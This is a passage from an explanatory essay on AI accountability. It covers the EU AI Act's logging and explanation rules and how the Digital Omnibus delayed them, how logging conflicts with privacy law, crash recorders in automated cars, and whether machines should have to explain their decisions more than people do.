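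The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold protected information, such as trade secrets, must show it to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The customer might not see everything, but the company can't refuse to explain simply by calling its model a secret.

The AI Act's main requirements concern "high-risk" systems. These include programs that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, and AI in products such as medical devices. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements in the sections containing Articles 12 and 13 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.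 Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish guidance on how to comply.

A care robot that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the 2028 date. An ordinary music recommender isn't on the list, so it doesn't have to keep these logs.

According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is also exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A private lender that installs a credit model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without the logs required of a lender that installs a new type of model two months later.

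The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, but a borrower who was refused a loan may not be able to rely on it yet. The article covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It also gives her a right to an explanation only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. In the meantime, she can use the GDPR if the decision was fully automated. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that EU institutions were still negotiating separate changes to the GDPR.

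The logging requirement could conflict with privacy law. Beaudouin and colleagues note that the EU's top court struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep connection records for up to two years. The AI Act's minimum is more modest, generally requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months. But a care robot's logs may be far more intimate than a list of phone calls, so its maker still has to decide which video to store and who can see it.

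Rules for cars require records of events but not explanations for them. A conventional event data recorder stores facts such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. Under UN Regulation 157, a car that can keep its lane without constant supervision also has to record when the system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over and when it starts an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use this to establish whether the person or the car was driving. Neither recorder has to store how the software labelled the objects it detected, so they wouldn't have captured the changing labels that helped to explain the crash in Tempe.

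### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

The best argument against holding machines to a stricter standard than humans is that people would lose good decisions. Suppose radiologists miss 10 tumours in every 100, and an opaque program misses 6. When asked about a scan, a radiologist can say the shadow looked harmless, and the hospital will usually accept that. If the hospital rejects the program for not giving a better explanation, it will miss four more tumours in every 100.

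The radiologist's answer may not be true. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite research showing that people are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons. Mohammadi and colleagues report a similar argument by Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, who thinks it is better to judge an AI by observing its results over time than by asking for its reasons.

Supporters of a stricter standard for machines can reply that a machine's mistakes spread further. A prejudiced loan officer might treat a few hundred people unfairly, but an applicant can try another branch. If every branch uses the same program, she will face the same fault at each one. People also face pressures that don't work on a machine, such as the fear of losing their job or having to answer questions in court.

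A demand that would be intrusive or impossible for a person can also be easy for a machine to meet. A hospital can rerun the same version of a program on a stored scan, but nobody can replay a radiologist's thoughts. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that machines don't feel social pressure, so one of the reasons for letting juries keep their reasoning secret doesn't apply to them. They still prefer to hold AI to a standard similar to the human one for now, because this stops companies from using AI to avoid explanations that their employees would have to give, and avoids demands that might hold back useful systems. They expected the right standard to change with the technology, and admitted that in 2017 there was little data on the burden of providing explanations.

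The radiology example is a strong argument against making an explanation a condition of using a program, but a much weaker one against stricter rules on records, because storing the scan and the software version doesn't make the program miss more tumours. Norvig's approach needs good records too, since a hospital that doesn't keep the program's results can't tell whether it misses 6 tumours in 100 or 16. But a patient whose tumour the program missed can't tell from a low average error rate whether the hospital was at fault. She would need to know what happened in her own case.
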